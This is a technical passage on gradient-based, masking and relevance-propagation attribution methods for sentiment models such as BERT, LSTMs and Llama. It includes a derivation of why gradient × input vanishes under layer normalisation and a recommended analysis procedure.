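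LIME also needs many masked copies of the input, and its results depend on how it masks words. Bastings and colleagues tested it on BERT with a two-token rule planted in SST-2. LIME found 88% of the planted tokens when it masked words with the unknown-word token and 62% when it used BERT's own mask token. They suspect that the mask token works worse because fine-tuning on the classification task never uses it.

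### Why gradient × input can collapse in BERT

BERT normalises each token's vector before its first layer. Let $\mathbf{x}$ be the vector that enters this normalisation, $\mathbf{u}$ the same vector after subtracting the average of its entries, and $v$ the variance of its entries. Then

$$N(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny stabilising constant that prevents division by zero. Without $\epsilon$, multiplying $\mathbf{x}$ by any positive number $c$ leaves $N(\mathbf{x})$ unchanged, and with it the logit $f$. Differentiating $f(c\,\mathbf{x}) = f(\mathbf{x})$ with respect to $c$ at $c = 1$ gives

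$$\mathbf{x} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f = 0$$

The left-hand side is gradient × input, so the method gives every token a score of zero, however much the token contributes to the prediction. The gradient can have a large norm, but it is always perpendicular to the input vector.

The stabilising constant leaves a small remainder:

$$\mathbf{x} \cdot \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} f = \frac{\epsilon}{v + \epsilon}\; N(\mathbf{x}) \cdot \nabla_{N} f$$

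The second factor is the gradient × input score just after the normalisation. The first factor shrinks it almost to nothing. With $\epsilon = 10^{-12}$, a common setting in BERT software, and a variance of 0.01, the first factor is about $10^{-10}$. Rounding errors in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can easily be larger than the product.

Integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros doesn't solve the problem. Its path changes only the length of each vector, so the logit stays the same along almost the whole path. At a fraction $\alpha$ of the full length, the gradient is $1/\alpha$ times as large as at the real input and still at right angles to the vector. The remainder from $\epsilon$ also grows by the same factor for every token, so the sum should rank tokens in almost the same order as gradient × input. The logit changes only where the vectors are so short that $\epsilon$ matters, at around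 $\alpha = 10^{-5}$ in this example. Even 1,000 equal steps miss this change because they begin at $\alpha = 0.001$.

Bastings and colleagues' results fit this prediction. On BERT, gradient × input and zero-baseline integrated gradients have the same precision in all nine planted-token settings, and their mean ranks differ by at most 1. The precision stays the same with 100 or 1,000 steps, and with logits or probabilities. The two methods differ on the LSTM, which has no such normalisation. For a token in context in IMDB reviews, gradient × input scores 0.35 and integrated gradients 0.67.

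The ranks also look like noise with a random sign. For single tokens in SST-2, gradient × input ranked the planted token first in 29% of texts, but its mean rank was 17. In the other texts, its average rank must have been about 24, near the bottom of the list for sentences of this length.

This explanation is still an inference. The paper describes the vector it uses only as the "input word embedding", and BERT adds a position vector and a segment vector to the word's embedding before it normalises the sum. If the software takes scores at the word embedding $\mathbf{e}$, and $\mathbf{p}$ is the sum of the other two vectors, the argument gives $(\mathbf{e} + \mathbf{p}) \cdot \mathbf{g} = 0$ and so

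$$\mathbf{e} \cdot \mathbf{g} = -\,\mathbf{p} \cdot \mathbf{g}$$

The word's score would then be the score of the position and segment vectors with the sign reversed. This would be a strange measure of the word's importance, but it needn't be zero. Shortening only $\mathbf{e}$ along the path would also change the direction of the sum, so there would be no reason to expect identical results from the two methods. The matching results therefore suggest that the researchers used the full sum. A logit that rose linearly from zero would also produce matching results, but that is unlikely with twelve layers of attention.

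The researchers have released their models and data, so anyone could test this explanation by computing $\lvert \mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{g} \rvert / (\lVert \mathbf{x} \rVert \lVert \mathbf{g} \rVert)$ for the vectors their code uses. If the explanation is right, this ratio is close to zero for every token. The explanation would also account for why BERT's mask token made a better baseline than zeros in most of their settings, since a path from the mask token changes a vector's direction as well as its length.

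The derivation doesn't carry over directly to Llama-type models. As Jantsch and colleagues describe, these models normalise a copy of each vector for the attention layer and then add the layer's output to the original:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{x} + F(N(\mathbf{x}))$$

Doubling every $\mathbf{x}$ leaves $F$ unchanged but doubles the other term, so $\mathbf{y}$ changes direction and the logit can change. Gradient × input can therefore be nonzero, but it omits whatever a word contributes through the first attention layer, because that layer's output doesn't depend on the length of the embedding.

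Gradient × input and integrated gradients no longer coincide on Llama-3.1-8B. In Jantsch and colleagues' masking test of that model on IMDB, gradient × input scored 1.69, barely above the random baseline of 1.49, while integrated gradients scored 11.12.

### Smoothed gradients and relevance propagation

SmoothGrad, a method from 2017, addresses a different defect, the tendency of gradients to change erratically between neighbouring inputs. It adds random noise to the embeddings several times and averages the gradients:

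$$\bar{\mathbf{g}}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} f(\mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\eta}_k)$$

Each $\boldsymbol{\eta}_k$ is a fresh sample of noise that needs its own backward pass. Smoothing can't help with Toy 1, because the gradient is the same everywhere. In Toy 2, noise with a standard deviation of 1 along $\mathbf{w}$ sometimes moves "superb" back to the steep part of the curve. Its average gradient norm rises from 0.0099 to about 0.05, while that of the neutral word "film" falls from 1 to about 0.61. "Film" still ranks first, by a factor of 12 instead of 100. More noise would narrow the gap further, but it would move the vectors so far from the original words that the map would hardly describe the sentence.

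Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the strongest method after occlusion in the LSTM deletion tests by Arras and colleagues, doesn't use slopes in the ordinary way. It starts with the logit and divides it among the inputs of each layer in proportion to what each one added. If unit $i$ has value $a_i$ and passes $a_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$, its share is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{h} a_h w_{hj}}\, R_j$$

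Functions such as tanh pass their relevance back unchanged, so saturation doesn't shrink it. In Toy 2, "superb" therefore receives 0.995 and "little" receives −0.462. Computing these scores takes one forward pass and one modified backward pass. The ratio can become huge if positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, so implementations add a small constant to the denominator.

LRP also needs a rule for products. A common choice for LSTMs gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate that multiplies it. That rule misses a word that acts only through a gate. If "expected" determines how much "superb" counts in "I expected a superb film", "superb" receives all the relevance, even though changing the verb would reverse the label.

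Transformers add more steps that need rules, including the softmax in attention. Jantsch and colleagues point out that softmax outputs depend on all the attention scores and stay above zero even for zero inputs, which makes a simple proportional rule unstable. They use an approximation from AttnLRP, a 2024 version of LRP for transformers. Normalisation can be handled by treating the divisor as a constant. In BERT, this would remove the factor $\epsilon/(v+\epsilon)$ and restore the score that gradient × input loses.

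### Explaining one label against another

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, proposed the contrastive gradient norm, which removes effects that two answers share. It explains why a model predicted a target token $t$ instead of another token, which they call the foil, $r$:

$$\text{score}_i = \left\lVert \nabla_{\mathbf{x}_i} (f_t - f_r) \right\rVert_1$$

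The method subtracts one label's logit from the other's before the backward pass, so it takes about as much compute as an ordinary gradient. In the earlier example, "film" raises both labels' logits equally and "superb" moves them in opposite directions. The ordinary norm ranks "film" first, but the contrastive norm is 0 for "film" and 2 for "superb".

Yin and Neubig's example is the prediction of "barking" after "Can you stop the dog from". Gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the token just before the prediction, which helps the model choose a verb ending in "-ing". The contrastive explanation highlights "dog" when the foil is "crying" and "stop" when the foil is "walking".

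"Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations" tested versions of the gradient norm, gradient × input and erasure (occlusion) that explain why a model predicted one word rather than another. It applied them to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, using pairs of sentences in which one was grammatical and the other was not. Simple rules identified the word that determined the correct form, such as the subject of a verb. Overall, the contrastive scores agreed with these rules better than the ordinary scores, which didn't always beat random ones. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction. If the same is true for sentiment, which the paper did not test, contrastive scores would be especially useful when the review comes long before the answer in a prompt.

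Contrast doesn't help with every defect. In a classifier with a single logit, the negative logit is $-f$, so the contrast doubles every gradient and leaves the ranking unchanged. In Toy 2, "film" would still rank above "superb". The norm also still has no sign, which is partly why Yin and Neubig left both versions of it out of their user study. On two of their three measures, the norm agreed less well with the grammar rules than the other methods did.

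### Methods from 2026

**Grad-ELLM.** Huang and Chan take the gradient inside the attention layers instead of at the word embeddings. For each layer, they compute the gradient of the answer's logit with respect to the attention output at the last position. They multiply it by what each token adds to that output:

$$H_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \sum_c \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial o_c}\, \lambda_i\, v_{ic}\right)$$

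Here $o_c$ is entry $c$ of the attention output, $v_{ic}$ is the same entry of token $i$'s value vector, and $\lambda_i$ measures how well the token matches the query. The method rescales the raw match scores to run from 0 to 1 because softmax weights would concentrate on a few tokens. It then combines the results from several layers.

This amounts to gradient × input on the information that a token passes to the answer, so a separator with a short value vector gets little credit. But taking the maximum with zero discards evidence against the label, so Grad-ELLM can't show that "little" counts against "Positive". In later layers, the vector at the position of "film" may also contain information from "superb", and the method would credit that information to "film".

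Grad-ELLM's gain on sentiment data is modest. In the soft-masking test that measures the effect of keeping words, with attention recomputed, it beat random scores for both models on both SST-2 and IMDB. In the removal test, it beat random on IMDB, scoring 0.437 against 0.412 for one model and 0.436 against 0.420 for the other. On SST-2, it was about level with random for one model (0.315 against 0.312) and below it for the other (0.431 against 0.466). Plain saliency did worse than Grad-ELLM in three of the four comparisons on each test. In the paper's positive example, Grad-ELLM marks "engrossing" and "never boring". Huang and Chan caution that they designed Grad-ELLM to spread scores over all the relevant text, so it may be less suited to tests that depend on a few top-ranked words.

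**HETA.** Pramanik and colleagues add second derivatives to detect effects that a near-zero gradient misses. Their score is

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ measures how much information flows from the token to the prediction through attention. $S_i$ estimates the curvature of the answer's log-probability around the token's embedding. $I_i$ is the change in the output probabilities when the method masks the token. By default, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5.

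The curvature term wouldn't raise "superb" above "film" in Toy 2, because a curve that has flattened out has little slope and little curvature. The second derivative of the log-probability along $\mathbf{w}$ has a magnitude of 0.007 for "superb" and 0.233 for "film". The masking term does rank "superb" higher, with 0.121 for "superb" and 0 for "film". Any improvement would therefore come from the masking term, which is a form of occlusion, and the final ranking would depend on the relative weights of the two terms.

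The paper's main experiments use no sentiment data. They cover story questions, biographies, long-distance word associations and 2,000 paragraphs that mix an irrelevant story with the answer to a science question. HETA had the highest scores throughout, but the measurements are doubtful. On the mixed paragraphs, the metric is the share of the attribution score on the relevant passage minus the share on the story. Since the shares add up to 1, the result can't exceed 1, yet the paper reports 4.80 for GPT-J and 5.10 for Llama, so the definition must be missing some scaling. The other tests use the older soft-masking metrics, which, according to Huang and Chan, reward methods whose attribution scores are high on average.

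HETA also needs a masked pass for each token and repeated second-derivative calculations. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that it runs more slowly and uses more memory. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, they computed the second derivatives only in the last six layers.

**Layer-wise Target Propagation (LTP).** Jantsch and colleagues start from the vector that the model uses to compute the answer's logit and carry it backward through the network. At each layer they add a correction for the feed-forward part and another for attention:

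$$\mathbf{t}_{\text{mid}} = \mathbf{t}^{(l+1)} + g_{\text{FFN}}(\mathbf{t}^{(l+1)}), \qquad \mathbf{t}^{(l)} = \mathbf{t}_{\text{mid}} + g_{\text{att}}(\mathbf{t}_{\text{mid}})$$

LTP scores a token by taking the dot product of its embedding with the vector that arrives at its position. Gradient × input has the same form, but LTP changes the derivatives that cause problems. It treats the normalisation divisor as a constant. For a curved activation function, it uses the ratio of output to input instead of the slope, much as DeepLIFT does. In Toy 2, this rule would give "superb" a ratio of $\tanh(3)/3 = 0.332$ instead of a slope of 0.0099, which would produce the correct score of 0.995. Where the network multiplies two quantities, LTP splits the credit between them so that the product isn't counted twice.

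Jantsch and colleagues tested LTP on IMDB with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They zeroed the embeddings of review tokens, left the instruction intact and recorded the probability of the correct answer. Disruption is that probability when the top tokens are removed (lower is better), and recovery is the probability when only the top tokens are kept (higher is better). The total is the difference between the two.

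| Method | Disruption | Recovery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.44 | 85.93 | 1.49 |
| Gradient | 84.52 | 84.58 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 82.65 | 84.34 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.29 | 92.41 | 11.12 |
| Attention, last layer | 79.68 | 91.57 | 11.89 |
| LTP | 69.34 | 99.51 | 30.17 |

LTP's lead is large, and it takes only one forward and one backward pass, though storing the intermediate values takes a lot of memory. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that it does well on reviews because it collects evidence scattered over many words. But the test has the usual weakness of zeroed embeddings, and the comparison comes from LTP's developers. The total also doesn't show whether the top words express sentiment.

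LTP has other limits. Its scores depend on how it divides credit between multiplied quantities, and the developers chose equal weights after trying several settings, mainly on factual prompts. It discards second-order interactions, so it may fail where several words act strongly together. It also explains only one logit, so it misses words that help an answer only by lowering the logits of other answers. Jantsch and colleagues suggest a different target for such cases but leave the problem to future work.

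### A working procedure

The analyst should choose which outputs to compare before looking at any map. For a prompted model, the comparison is usually the logit of "Positive" minus the logit of "Negative". For a five-class model, it could be "very positive" against either "positive" or "negative", and these two comparisons may depend on different words. The analyst should also fix the reduction, the baseline and the vector at which the software computes its scores in advance, because changing any of these afterwards makes it easy to find a map that looks right.

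The next step is to run at least two methods that work in different ways, such as a gradient norm and a masking method. Agreement between similar methods is weak evidence that they are right. On BERT, gradient × input and zero-baseline integrated gradients agreed almost perfectly but still missed the planted token in 71% of the SST-2 texts. The choice of methods also depends on the network. For BERT, the planted-token results favour the gradient norm, with LIME as a check. For an LSTM, LRP or gradient × input is a better start. For a Llama-type model, integrated gradients or LTP has more support on IMDB than the plain gradient.

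Disagreements between methods can suggest what went wrong. If "film" has a large gradient norm but an occlusion score near zero, the model may be sensitive to small changes in a word that contributes little. A small gradient norm and a large occlusion score for "superb" suggest saturation. If "superb" and "brilliant" both have high LIME weights but occlusion scores near zero, either word may be enough to support the prediction without the other.

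Finally, the analyst runs the replacement test on the top words from every map, including words on which the maps disagree, and records the chosen logit difference after each replacement.
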